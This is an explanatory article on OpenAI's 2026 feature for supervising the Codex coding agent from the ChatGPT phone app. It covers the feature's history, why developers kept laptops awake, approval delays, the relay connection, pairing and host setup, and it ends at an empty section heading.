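# Codex in the ChatGPT mobile app: steering a coding agent from a phone

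## What did OpenAI announce on May 14, 2026?

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI released a preview of a feature that lets users supervise Codex, its AI coding agent, from the ChatGPT app on iOS or Android. Codex reads files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result. In the app, users can see what Codex is doing, give it new instructions and approve actions that need their permission. Codex and the project's code still run on a laptop, desktop or remote machine, not on the phone.

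### One task, from request to diff

An ordinary chatbot returns text, which the programmer copies into a project and tries out. A coding agent also tries out the code itself. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the action specified in its output, such as reading a file or running a command, until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

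One of the manual's examples is a bug on a settings page. A user switches on "Enable alerts", clicks Save and sees the word "Saved", but after a refresh the switch is off again. The programmer types those steps into Codex and names any files that look suspicious. The programmer also tells Codex to keep the fix small, leave alone the interface that other parts of the program rely on, and add a test if feasible. Codex starts the app and repeats the steps to reproduce the failure, then searches the code behind the Save button.

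OpenAI doesn't give the cause of the bug, but suppose the page shows "Saved" without sending the new value to the server. Codex adds the missing line, writes a test that would fail if the bug came back, repeats the original steps and runs the project's checks. The programmer then gets a diff, which shows the lines of code the agent added, removed or changed, perhaps one new line in the settings code and a dozen in a test file. After reading it, the programmer accepts it, discards it or asks for something different.

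That exchange, from the first request through everything Codex did to any follow-up, is a thread. A user can leave a thread and resume it later, or run several at once, though OpenAI advises against letting two threads change the same files. The host is the computer that Codex runs on and whose files, credentials and tools it uses. In the example, it is the programmer's own laptop.

A sandbox on the host limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach. OpenAI's security documentation explains that an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. When it introduced its desktop app, OpenAI (2026) said that by default Codex may edit files in the folder or branch where it is working, but must ask before it runs a command that needs more access, such as to the network. So if the test for the settings page depends on a software package that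 the laptop lacks, Codex pauses and makes an approval request before downloading it. If the user has left the desk, the task can wait for hours, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out in its report on the phone launch.

### Codex before May 2026

OpenAI first used the name Codex for a code-writing model that it retired in 2023, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI launches Codex*. OpenAI released the coding agent on April 16, 2025 as Codex CLI, a program for the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It published the program's source code, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, called Codex CLI the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019.

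A month later, on May 16, OpenAI announced a second Codex, a cloud agent, in *Introducing Codex* (2025). Each task ran in its own isolated environment on remote servers, with a copy of the user's code, and typically took between one and 30 minutes. Around the end of that summer, OpenAI joined the two products under one ChatGPT account so that users could move work between their own machines and the cloud.

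Tasks were getting longer, too. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), published in September, reported test runs in which the company's new model worked alone for more than seven hours. Codex became generally available on October 6, and users could now also give it tasks from Slack, the workplace chat service, according to OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025).

OpenAI released the Codex desktop app for macOS on February 2, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). OpenAI designed it for people who run several agents at once. It groups threads by project and lets the user comment on a diff inside the thread. A Windows version followed on March 4.

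On April 16, OpenAI gave Codex "computer use", the ability to operate ordinary Mac applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing with its own cursor. The same release, described in OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), also let Codex schedule future work and resume a long task over days or weeks. "Coding agent" had become a slightly narrow label by then, because the Codex that a phone directs on a Mac can also open the Mac's other applications.

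### What the phone could do, and for whom

According to OpenAI's launch post, *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), users can review Codex's output, approve commands, change models, move among all their threads and start new ones from a phone. The phone receives screenshots, terminal output, test results, diffs and approval requests from the host as Codex works. SiliconANGLE noted that users can also stop the agent when it has chosen a poor approach, before it uses more of their paid allowance.

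Codex still runs on the host, which in OpenAI's examples is a laptop, a dedicated Mac mini or a remote environment managed by an employer. Files, credentials and permissions stay on that machine, and the phone connects to it through a relay, OpenAI's message-passing service, after a one-time pairing. Android Authority, in *OpenAI Codex is coming to mobile so you can build apps* (2026), likened the phone to a remote control centre, which is about right. OpenAI claimed the app offers more than remote control of a single task, with some justification, because it loads the host's live state. A thread started at the desk appears on the phone with its project context, and a thread started on the phone uses the same files and setup as one started at the keyboard.

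The preview worked on iOS and Android, and 9to5Mac also listed the iPad in *OpenAI brings Codex to ChatGPT for iPhone, iPad, and Android*. On the computer, it required the Codex app for macOS. OpenAI promised Windows support "soon", although the Windows desktop app had already existed for more than two months.

OpenAI announced the feature "across all plans, including Free and Go" (Go is the $8-a-month tier), and Engadget reported the same in *OpenAI brings its Codex coding app to mobile*. Some reports wrongly limited it to paid plans. The mistake is understandable, because in September 2025 Codex came only with the Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans. OpenAI added Free and Go users with the desktop app in February 2026, and then only "for a limited time". The Codex manual is also inconsistent. Its overview lists only the original five plans, while its quickstart guide lists Codex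 as part of every ChatGPT plan.

The plans differ in how much work they allow. OpenAI pitches the Free plan at "quick coding tasks" and the $20 Plus plan at a few focused sessions a week. Free users could also connect a phone, but they probably had less work running on the host to check.

OpenAI's manual grades the maturity of some Codex features as under development, experimental, beta or stable. "Preview" is not one of these grades, but the closest is probably beta, which OpenAI defines as complete in most respects but liable to change after feedback. During the preview, OpenAI gradually rolled out phone control to people with current versions of both apps, without support for Windows hosts. The preview lasted six weeks. On June 25 OpenAI made phone control generally available on all plans under the name Codex Remote, with Mac and Windows hosts, according to the summary of its release notes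 in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026).

OpenAI illustrated the launch with four imagined uses. In one, a programmer asks Codex for a refactor (a reorganisation of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged) before leaving for the office. Midway through the commute, Codex finds two workable approaches and needs a decision. The programmer reads the trade-offs on the phone and picks one, and the work continues during the commute.

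Another of the four examples involves no programming. Someone comes out of back-to-back meetings with a customer call coming up and finds that a support problem has spread across Slack, email, documents and browser-based tools. From their phone, they ask Codex to gather the latest updates, flag the open questions and write a short briefing, which it can refresh if new details arrive before the call. Both examples are OpenAI's own sketches of how people might use its product, so they are evidence only of what the company had in mind. The second does show how far the intended audience had moved beyond programmers. The task depends on access to the user's work accounts and documents, which the user's own computer often already has.

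### What was new

Users could already start Codex tasks from the ChatGPT app a year before the announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI makes its AI coding assistant Codex available on iOS and Android* was therefore too broad in describing monitoring and managing Codex's work from a phone as new.

LatestLY's *ChatGPT New Feature Update* (2025) reported the news on May 19, 2025, three days after the cloud agent launched. According to the matching entry in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026), iPhone users could start tasks, view diffs and "push PRs" away from their desks. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change into a project's shared code.) The June 2025 entries include fixes to the iOS version, including one for follow-up tasks that appeared twice in the list, so this was a working feature that OpenAI maintained. In October 2025, the Slack integration gave anyone with Slack on their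 phone a second way to use Codex.

All of this ran in OpenAI's cloud. The day after the 2026 launch, the developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that the mobile app had had a Codex section "for a while, but only for the cloud version", and that the update could connect to a Mac running Codex.

The difference matters because a cloud thread works on a copy of the project, while a local thread works on the original files with that machine's tools and credentials. To use a cloud thread, the user puts the project on GitHub, a hosting service for code, and Codex clones it into an isolated environment. The cloud thread can't access work that exists only on the laptop unless the user hands the task over from there, which sends the current state of the project along. Even then, it can't use programs that only the laptop can run. At launch, the cloud agent had no internet access while it worked, which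 would have ruled out the customer briefing, but OpenAI made access optional in June 2025.

The other gap was steering. In May 2025 OpenAI listed being unable to correct the agent during a task as a limitation of the cloud version. Someone with a phone could start a task and read the result later, but could do little in between. That was tolerable when tasks took half an hour at most, but it suits day-long work less well. The desktop app added mid-run steering in February 2026, and the phone preview extended it to people away from their desks.

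Starting May 14, 2026, a new feature let users direct Codex on their own machines from a phone, including threads already under way there. More of the announcement may have been new for Android users, since OpenAI's 2025 pages mention only the iOS app. Axios noted in *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* that Anthropic's rival coding agent, Claude Code, was already available on mobile.

Mistakes can also do more damage on a host than in the cloud. If a cloud task goes wrong, the user can usually discard the copy, but on a host the agent may be working on the only version of a file or in an application where the user is signed in. MacRumors, in *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026), reported that tasks sent from a phone use the desktop's files, apps and browser, and that OpenAI warned users to pair only devices they own and trust.

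### The other releases of the day

The same announcement included four items aimed mostly at companies. The most relevant to phone control was Remote SSH, which runs Codex on another machine over SSH, the standard encrypted way to log in to a remote computer. Remote SSH had been in alpha, an early test stage, since April, and OpenAI now made it generally available on all plans. The desktop app finds the machines listed in a user's SSH settings and can run threads on them. Once connected, those machines can be reachable from the phone too. Many companies keep their code and credentials on managed remote servers, so without Remote SSH their staff would have had limited use for the phone feature.

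Hooks also became generally available on every plan. A hook is a script that Codex runs at a set point in its work. A company might use one to scan prompts for passwords before they go to the model, or to log conversations. Programmatic access tokens, for Business and Enterprise customers, are credentials with limited permissions for automated systems, such as those that test and release software.

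Finally, OpenAI announced support for HIPAA-compliant use of Codex. HIPAA is the American law that protects patients' health information. The support applied only to eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers running Codex in a local environment, which OpenAI specified as the command line, the code editor and the app. This excluded Codex's own cloud.

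## Why were developers carrying half-open laptops?

People had started carrying their laptops around slightly open so that a coding agent could keep running, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI is making it easier to keep tabs on your AI coding* (2026), published on the day of the launch. The outlet had first reported the habit two days earlier, on May 12, after talking to users of agents such as Codex and Claude Code, who took their open laptops to offices, schools and ice rinks. A summary of the May 12 article on the website Flalingo also mentions airports and gyms, and names Geoff Chan, Alison Kaizer and Arav Jain among the interviewees.

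The interviewees feared that if their laptops went to sleep, they would lose anything from a few minutes' to several hours' progress, according to AI Minor News' *Losing Isn't an Option* (2026), an AI-written digest of the article. One, a father at his daughters' skating practice, put his open laptop on a shelf in the changing room and kept looking back at it while he untied their skates. Another suspected that strangers saw her as the middle-aged version of an "iPad kid". A third, a 15-year-old from Arkansas, was building a startup with his cousin and used three different coding agents.

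The day after the launch, a Semafor writer said that once you start using a tool like Codex, you have "perhaps a dozen different projects running simultaneously" and must keep checking on the agents. For some people, the reason was partly emotional. In The Star's *Sorry, Mom, you're chatting with an AI agent, not your son* (2026), published in March, a 28-year-old founder who ran two companies on AI agents admitted to feeling "angst" whenever he had none running.

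These reports are anecdotal. They show that some people carried half-open laptops and why, but not how many did. Business Insider sought out people with the habit, and the Semafor writer was a keen user who had already asked OpenAI for phone access. OpenAI also used the story to promote the new feature. It joined in the joke while teasing the feature earlier in May, and its launch video showed several laptops open just far enough to stay on.

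### What a closed lid does to an agent

A local agent's language model runs on the AI company's servers, while the program that carries out the model's instructions runs on the laptop. The agent needs both to finish a task.

Suppose Codex is fixing the settings page from the earlier example, and the programmer shuts the laptop while the project's tests are running. Closing the lid normally puts the laptop to sleep. The operating system freezes every program, including Codex and the tests, and keeps their state in memory while the processor stops. The laptop also drops its network connection. If the model was in the middle of a reply, the rest can't reach the laptop, and the server eventually times out. The model can't continue the work by itself because the files and tests are on the sleeping laptop.

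When the lid opens again, the programs resume where they froze. The thread and anything Codex had saved to disk are still there. The old connection has dropped, though, so Codex has to resend its last request, and if that fails, the user may have to restart the task by hand. A download can stop partway, and a test with a time limit can fail because of the hours it spent frozen.

Flalingo's statement that "progress is lost" is therefore too strong for most cases. The user mainly loses the time the laptop spends asleep, plus perhaps a step or two that the agent must repeat. That can still be a long delay. If someone closes the lid at six in the evening, expecting the agent to work for two more hours, that work will still be unfinished at nine the next morning.

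Scheduled work has the same weakness. Anthropic's Cowork, a relative of Claude Code for general office tasks, can run jobs at set times, but only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. If the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, Cowork runs the job later, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

Holding the lid ajar keeps the laptop awake because it sleeps only when the lid is nearly shut. Someone carrying it through an airport still needs Wi-Fi or a phone's hotspot, or the agent will stall.

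### Other ways to keep it running

Many technically minded readers pointed out that a laptop can run with its lid shut, as Business Insider acknowledged. The usual suggestion was "caffeinate", a command that comes with every Mac. AI Minor News reports that the laptop carriers knew about it but felt more reassured keeping a finger in the hinge. Their caution was reasonable, because caffeinate stops an idle Mac from going to sleep but on its own doesn't normally override the lid.

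Other software can keep a closed MacBook working on mains power or battery. Keep Mac Awake's *Run Claude Code or Codex overnight on a MacBook* (2026), a guide by the maker of one such tool, recommends doing this with a timed session. By default the session ends when the battery falls to 20%, and the agent can end it sooner if the job is finished.

Running an agent this way heats the laptop and drains its battery. In *My laptop I leave at home for Claude*, the software engineer Craig Motlin describes how he used to take his MacBook to his children's activities or a coffee shop with Claude Code running. Within an hour the machine was very hot and the battery almost empty. Much of the load presumably came from building and testing the project, since the model runs elsewhere, so Motlin wrote a script that skipped those checks on battery power.

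The battery lasted longer, but the code got worse. When he ran the tests at home on each commit (a saved step in a project's history), he found failures throughout. Many wouldn't have happened if the agent had tested each step before starting the next. Fixing an early step could also cause conflicts with all the later ones. He then tried carrying a charger, but he couldn't always find an outlet and the laptop still ran hot.

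Motlin eventually chose to leave his laptop at home. It stays plugged in on his desk, an app called Amphetamine keeps it awake, and he logs in from his phone. This solves the heat and battery problems, but he concedes that he is "basically using my MacBook Pro as a desktop". He also had to set up the connection himself, using a private networking service, a login app and dictation software.

Denicola (2026) describes a similar complaint in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*. He wanted work to continue after he closed his laptop, and he wanted to switch between laptop and desktop without losing his place. His agents now run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, on a home desktop that he never turns off. He can fix bugs in live software from his phone on a train. But the setup took him months of tinkering and required a second computer. If the power or internet connection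 fails at home while he is away, he can't do much about it.

Denicola mentions a rented machine as an alternative. A computer in a data centre has no lid to close, and someone else maintains its power supply. In a January 2026 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter described running two or three Claude Code sessions at once on Anthropic's machines, and starting some of them from a phone while walking the dog. The commenter called this "moderately unsafe" for anyone with private code or secret keys, because these could leak. Another participant disliked the hosted version's results and preferred to log in to their own computer. A rented machine is a better long-term solution than holding a laptop open with a finger, but for many users it also means recreating the laptop's files, tools and accounts.

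### The person has to be there too

All of these remedies address only the need to keep the computer awake. Developers are also tied to the computer because the agent sometimes needs an answer, and someone has to be there to give it.

Keep Mac Awake's checklist for running agents unattended overnight covers power, the network and the closed lid, as well as the rules for what each agent may do without asking. Those rules matter because an agent can stop to wait for approval even if the Mac stays awake. The company's product only keeps the Mac awake, so it had little to gain from inventing the approval problem.

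How often an agent asks for permission depends on the task and the settings. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* found that Claude moved very quickly through local files, but when it had to debug something in the browser it would "ask for permission at every step of the way". In *First time vibecoding*, a programmer describes letting Claude generate 30 files of code and occasionally clicking "ok" before it ran a command or fetched a web page. The gaps between clicks were too short for other focused work, so the programmer watched YouTube in 30-second slices. This is a different problem from a laptop going to sleep, because the machine was on and the programmer was sitting in front of it, with little to do but wait for the next request.

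### Illustration: a request during lunch

The times in this example are invented. At noon a programmer gives Codex the settings-page bug, which is 30 minutes of work for the agent, and leaves for an hour's lunch. The laptop stays on the desk, plugged in and awake. At 12:05 Codex asks permission to download a software package it needs for a test.

Nobody sees the request until 1:00, so Codex waits for 55 minutes, does its remaining 25 minutes of work and finishes at 1:25. If the programmer had approved the download from a phone at 12:07, Codex would have finished at 12:32, and the diff would have been ready after lunch.

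So the missing answer delays the result by 53 minutes. A longer task would be delayed by the same amount, because the delay depends only on when the agent stops and when someone replies. The earlier the agent asks, the longer it waits for a reply, and a second request starts another wait. The delay doesn't matter if nobody needs the fix until the next day.

Now suppose the programmer leaves four agents running at noon, each with more than an hour of work to do. They stop for permission at 12:05, 12:20, 12:35 and 12:50. By 1:00 they have been idle for 55, 40, 25 and 10 minutes, a total of 130 out of a possible 240. This somewhat overstates the harm, since one person couldn't have reviewed four finished diffs at once. But the programmer still returns to four stopped, unfinished tasks.

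More agents also make an undisturbed lunch less likely. If each agent has a 30% chance of needing an answer during the hour, independently of the others, the chance that nothing stalls is 70% with one agent, about 24% with four (0.7⁴), and a little over 1% with a dozen. Someone with Semafor's dozen projects would almost always have at least one agent stop during lunch, even if the laptop stayed awake.

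A phone that shows approval requests loosens this second tie, but the requests can then interrupt developers while they are away from their desks. The other option is to let the agents work without asking for approval. Denicola wants as few approval interruptions as possible, ideally with permission checks switched off, so he keeps his agents in a virtual machine he can throw away.

### How many people worked like this?

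OpenAI's data suggest that few customers had close to a dozen agents to look after. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI employed or paid all six authors and has an interest in making heavy use look common, so the paper's modest figures for ordinary customers are easier to believe.

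They measured parallel work by each user's peak number of simultaneous turns during the week before June 11, 2026. A turn is one request and everything Codex does in response, and two turns counted as simultaneous if they belonged to different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds. By this measure, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never ran two agents at once that week. Most of the others peaked at two, so fewer than one in five in either group reached three.

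OpenAI's staff worked differently. Only 10.7% of them kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running together at some point in the week. They had no usage limits, plenty of training and colleagues who built the product. Johnston and colleagues present them as an example of what might happen elsewhere once limits on usage, training and support disappear, but say they don't represent a typical organisation today. Their experience may well explain some of the product's priorities, because people who build a tool tend to notice the problems they have with it themselves.

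Two small jobs that happen to overlap for 30 seconds count as parallel work, so the figures probably overstate how many people were managing several agents. But the data cover only Codex, so a user with one task in Codex and another in Claude Code would appear to be running one. The published figures also don't separate agents on a user's own computer from those in OpenAI's cloud, and only the local ones stop when the laptop's lid closes.

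Running time shows a similar gap between most users and the heaviest. On June 11 the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, simultaneous turns added up to about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Outside the company, running times were substantially lower, and the median user used Codex only occasionally. From early April to June, daily running time at the 99th percentile grew fastest inside OpenAI, by nearly 88%, compared with about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals.

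How the researchers calculated running time also bears on the lunch-hour problem. They excluded any gap of more than 30 minutes between responses, because in most such gaps Codex is waiting for the user. Their figures would leave out the 55-minute wait in the example but count a 20-minute wait as running time. So long waits happened often enough to need a rule, though Johnston and colleagues don't report how many there were or how much time users lost to them.

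Long tasks were more widespread than parallel ones. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request in a month that would have taken an experienced person an estimated eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests worth more than an hour of human work, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. An AI classifier estimated these durations from the text of the requests, using a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Codex may need far less time than a person would.

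Even so, these figures fit the half-open laptop better than the figures on parallel work do. The father at the ice rink needed only one task to keep running after he left his desk. The first request in a thread was also more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people tend to hand over the largest piece of work first, when they might want to leave.

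People running a dozen projects at once, as Semafor described, are a small minority of Codex users, and probably a minority even inside OpenAI. A much larger share, perhaps a quarter or more, could have had one long task running when they needed to be somewhere else, although the study didn't cover whether they carried their laptops around. Among people with personal plans who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* contrasted that figure with the talk of people managing armies of agents.

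## How does a phone control Codex on another computer?

The phone sends the user's instructions and decisions to OpenAI's relay, which passes them to the host, the computer where Codex does the work. Text, diffs, test results and screenshots come back the same way. The user must first pair the phone with the host, and the host must stay awake.

### One message, there and back

Suppose Codex has fixed the settings-page bug on a laptop at home, and the programmer, now on a bus, types "Run the settings tests again and show me the diff." The phone sends that one sentence to Codex. OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the main guide to the feature, says a phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages.

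The relay passes the sentence to the laptop, where Codex adds it to the thread. Codex then calls the model on OpenAI's servers and runs the tests on the laptop, as it would if the programmer were at the keyboard.

The laptop sends the test results to the model and, through the relay, to the phone. If the next step requires permission, an approval request appears on the phone and Codex waits for an answer. Otherwise it goes on to the diff. The phone can also alert the programmer when Codex finishes or needs attention.

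Besides files and credentials, the host provides plugins, browser sessions and MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data. If the programmer has signed in to a company bug tracker on the laptop, Codex may be able to use it for a task sent from the phone, even if the programmer has never opened that site on the phone. The host's sandbox and approval settings apply too.

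The project's files stay on the host, as OpenAI said at the launch, but parts of their contents leave it. OpenAI's relay sends the phone diffs containing lines of the project's code, terminal output with whatever a command printed, and screenshots of whatever was on the screen. Much of this would have left the host anyway, since the model has to read code and test results to do its job. Phone control adds a second route out of the host and shows the material on a second device.

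### Why the phone needs a relay

A laptop rarely has a fixed address on the internet, and home routers and company firewalls normally block connections from outside, so a phone on a mobile network usually can't connect to it directly. The owner could set the router to let outside connections through, but then strangers could try to get in as well. Motlin's private networking service was another way to reach the laptop.

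With a relay, the host opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI, which routers normally allow, and keeps it open so that messages from the phone can travel back along it. OpenAI says this keeps trusted machines reachable "without exposing them directly to the public internet". The relay also syncs each session's state across the user's devices, so a thread looks the same on the phone as on the laptop.

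OpenAI's public descriptions give little more detail than that, but part of Codex's code is open source. Navigara's *Anton Panasenko* (2026) collects one OpenAI engineer's notes on his changes to that code. They describe a websocket from the host to OpenAI's servers, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. In a change dated May 28, the host stopped using the user's ChatGPT access token to identify itself on this connection and began using a short-lived token made for the purpose. The host keeps this token only in memory but saves its own identity to disk, so it can get a new token and reconnect after a restart.

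These notes also help establish when the relay arrived. OpenAI described it on launch day, May 14, but *Codex Remote GA* (Vaughan, 2026) wrongly says that devices connected directly to the host during the preview and that OpenAI introduced the relay only with general availability in June. The article is right that the host makes an outgoing connection and opens no ports. The confusion may come from Codex's app server, the component that other programs connect to, which can also accept direct connections. Vaughan's second article, *Codex Remote Reaches GA*, attributes an encryption scheme to the phone connection that the engineer's notes place in a different component.

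The connection needed a good deal of repair during the preview. A host that failed to connect waited longer before each new attempt, with no upper limit, so a computer could be awake and online yet stay unreachable. On May 23 the engineer capped the wait at 30 seconds. On June 8 he fixed a fault in which one stuck request held up all the others and could make sessions drop and reconnect every five to seven seconds. Two days after general availability, he stopped hosts from giving up a valid token when OpenAI's servers had a temporary problem. Navigara doesn't show how many people ran into these faults, though several of the notes mention internal incident investigations.

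### Setting up the phone

Setup begins on the host. In the version that OpenAI documented in May, it went as follows:

1. The user opens the Codex desktop app on the host and selects "Set up Codex mobile".
2. The app shows a QR code. The user scans it with the phone, which opens ChatGPT.
3. In ChatGPT, the user confirms the account and workspace, which must be the same as on the host.
4. The user completes any extra login step that the account or employer requires, such as a one-time code, a company sign-on page or a passkey.
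5. The host appears in the phone's list. Back on the host, the user reviews which devices can connect, whether the computer should stay awake, and whether Codex may operate other applications or the Chrome browser.

The QR code appears on the host's screen, so someone has to be at the computer, or at least able to see the screen, to link a phone. A programmer who wants to use the feature while away therefore usually has to link the phone before leaving.

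Setup can easily fail when the phone and computer use different accounts, a problem OpenAI's troubleshooting advice mentions repeatedly. A programmer who uses a personal ChatGPT account on the phone and an employer's workspace on the laptop won't see the laptop in the list. If both devices use the employer's workspace, an administrator may still have to enable remote control. On October 30, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in the mobile app and switch between them, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). That should make the problem less annoying for people who keep work and personal accounts separate.

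Pairing gives a phone permission to control a host later, but the phone can connect only when the host is online and has remote control switched on. Since early June, Codex's code has allowed a host to create a pairing even while remote control is off. Signing out switches off remote control but keeps existing pairings.

### Laptop, always-on computer or remote machine

OpenAI suggests starting with the computer on which the user already runs Codex and adding another host only for continuous access or a different environment. The options differ mainly in how much setup they require and what can disconnect the phone.

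| Host | What Codex can use | Extra setup | What cuts the phone off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday laptop or desktop | The projects, accounts and tools already on it | Very little | The computer sleeps, goes offline or closes the app |
| Always-on computer | Whatever the user installs on it | Projects, credentials, plugins and tools | The same events, though they should be rarer |
| Remote machine over SSH | The remote machine's files, tools and computing power | SSH access, plus Codex on the remote machine | A failure of either the remote machine or the computer running the desktop app |

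An everyday laptop is the quickest computer to set up, but it is also the most likely to become unavailable because its owner carries it around. An always-on computer, such as a Mac mini, avoids this problem, but it starts without the projects and accounts that make the laptop useful. It also lacks any changes that exist only on the laptop, unless the user moves them over.

To connect a remote server, a programmer adds its name, address, username and key to the SSH settings file on the computer that runs the desktop app, then checks that an ordinary SSH login works. The programmer also installs and signs in to Codex on the server. The desktop app can then start Codex there over SSH, and the programmer picks a project folder.

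A message from the phone now has a longer way to go:

Phone → relay → computer running the desktop app → SSH → remote machine

According to the documentation, the phone connects to the computer running the desktop app, and that computer connects to the remote server. If the computer is a laptop and it goes to sleep, the phone loses its connection to the server, even though the server is still running. OpenAI's launch post was less specific, saying that remote environments could become accessible through "the same secure relay infrastructure", which sounds as if the phone might reach them directly.

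Renting a server doesn't by itself get rid of the half-open laptop, because the user still needs a middle computer that stays on. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a task already running on the server continues while the laptop sleeps, so it would be unwise to count on it.

OpenAI made the server easier to obtain in June with a plugin for DigitalOcean, a company that rents out virtual machines. The plugin lets Codex create a virtual machine, configure SSH access and connect it to the desktop app. Vaughan points out that DigitalOcean charges for the machine by the hour until the user deletes it.

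A user can also have several hosts and switch between them on the phone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user starts a thread from the phone on an always-on computer and later continues it from a laptop. Controlling one computer from another could be confusing, though. In *Codex remote from different machine*, a June 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user reported being able to control a Mac Studio from an iPhone but not from a MacBook Air. The MacBook's settings showed the Mac Studio with a green "connected" dot, but new threads still ran on the MacBook.

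The user discovered this by asking Codex to run `hostname`, a command that prints the computer's name. Another member recommended SSH for work between two desktops, although OpenAI's documentation describes a built-in way to do it. The thread closed without an explanation, but the MacBook was running a much older version of macOS, which may have been the cause. Running `hostname` is a sensible habit for anyone with more than one host, since a correct command can still do damage on the wrong computer.

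### Keeping the host reachable

The host computer has to be awake, online and running the desktop app, with the same account and workspace as the phone. If it sleeps, loses its network connection or stops running the app, remote access stops until it's available again.

For people who use their everyday Mac as the host, OpenAI recommends plugging it in and turning on a setting called "Keep this Mac awake". The launch version of OpenAI's *Remote connections* went no further than that. By late May, OpenAI had added rules for laptops:

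- With the lid open, a MacBook can stay reachable while it is plugged in.
- With the lid closed, it needs an external display as well as power.
- If the user chooses Sleep from the menu, remote access stops in either case.

Under these rules, a programmer can now leave the MacBook at home, plugged in and open, and take only the phone to the ice rink. But someone who has to bring the laptop can't close it, put it in a backpack and expect Codex to keep working.

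Programs keep running on a locked Mac, and since May 21 eligible users have been able to let Codex continue operating the Mac's applications after the screen locks. The Mac must stay awake, because sleep cuts the connection. Hall, in *ChatGPT for iOS and Android can now start Codex work on Windows*, mistakenly included sleep by describing this as remote access while the Mac is "locked and sleeping".

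Losing the phone's signal is much less serious than the host going offline. If the programmer's train enters a tunnel, Codex keeps working at home and stops only when it needs an answer. If the laptop's Wi-Fi fails, the phone loses contact and Codex can't reach the model, although a test that is already running may finish. If the relay itself failed, Codex would probably keep working, but the user couldn't see it. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, as OpenAI hasn't published an account of a relay outage.

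### From Mac only to Codex Remote

At launch, phone control worked only with a Mac, and users couldn't begin setup from the command line or a code editor. Support for Windows followed 15 days later, on May 29. According to OpenAI, people could now start work on a Windows host and follow and steer it from an iPhone, an Android phone or a Mac running Codex.

The same update let Codex operate Windows applications. According to the release notes that Hall quotes, it did so in the foreground, so it would get in the way of anyone using the PC at the same time. That matters less when the owner is out with a phone. At first, this ability was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

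When OpenAI made the feature generally available as Codex Remote on June 25, it began requiring each phone to pair separately with each host, using an authenticated QR code. Connections used since June 8 remained paired, but users had to pair older, inactive ones again. OpenAI doesn't describe the previous arrangement in detail, but the change implies that a pairing had been less specific to one phone and one computer.

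A QR code doesn't help on a machine without a screen, such as a server. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0-alpha.21* (2026) lists a new command, `codex remote-control pair`, in a test build released on the same day. The command prints a short-lived pairing code that the user can enter on another device. According to the engineer's notes in Navigara, some people were already running remote control as a background program but had no command to produce this code. The background program must already be running, because the new command doesn't start it.

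This could let some servers connect to the relay directly, without a desktop computer in between. But OpenAI's announcement that day named only Mac and Windows hosts, and the command first appeared in an early test version. It was probably more useful to people who already ran Codex from the command line than to someone setting up a first server.

### How it works since the apps merged

On July 9, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, which has Chat for conversation, Work for longer office tasks, and Codex for software. People who already had the Codex app could update it as usual and keep their projects. OpenAI promised in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that people would still be able to access desktop Codex projects from the phone.

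In May, users opened a Codex section in the mobile app. After the merger, they could no longer select Codex there and instead found their desktop threads under a tab called Remote, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*. Someone looking for Codex on their phone that summer could easily have concluded that OpenAI had removed it.

Setup has also moved. In the late-August version of OpenAI's *Working on your phone*, the user opens Settings on the computer, then Connections, then "Control this Mac or PC", and selects "Set up" or "Add". As before, the user then scans the QR code, selects the computer, and keeps it awake, online and signed in to the same account and workspace. OpenAI now calls the jobs "computer tasks" and stresses that the computer works with its local files, desktop apps and browser. The connection has changed little since June, but OpenAI now presents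 it to people who may never write code.

The ChatGPT desktop app also still supports SSH connections after the merger. Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox* explains how to link the app to an isolated environment made with Docker, a tool for packaging software. The environment must have the `codex` command installed. The user adds an SSH connection under Settings and Connections and picks a folder. These steps are the same as in May, except for the app's name.

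In August, OpenAI released a public preview of the desktop app for Linux, which many programmers and most servers use. The announcement doesn't mention whether a phone could control Codex on a Linux desktop. Later that month, chats pinned in the desktop app began to appear as pinned on iPhones too, but not on Android.

On September 29, OpenAI introduced Codex Cloud, which runs coding tasks in reusable environments that hold a project's code and tools. Users can start and continue tasks from the desktop, the web or a phone, and OpenAI says the tasks can continue while the user's computer is asleep. Like the 2025 cloud agent, Codex Cloud can't access anything that exists only on the user's own computer, so phone users still need Remote to work with it.

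The Remote tab may have moved. On December 2, OpenAI began rolling out a new mobile layout that lets Plus, Pro and Business users pin favourite features to a bar and find others under a More tab, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026).

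## What does a user permit by approving a command?

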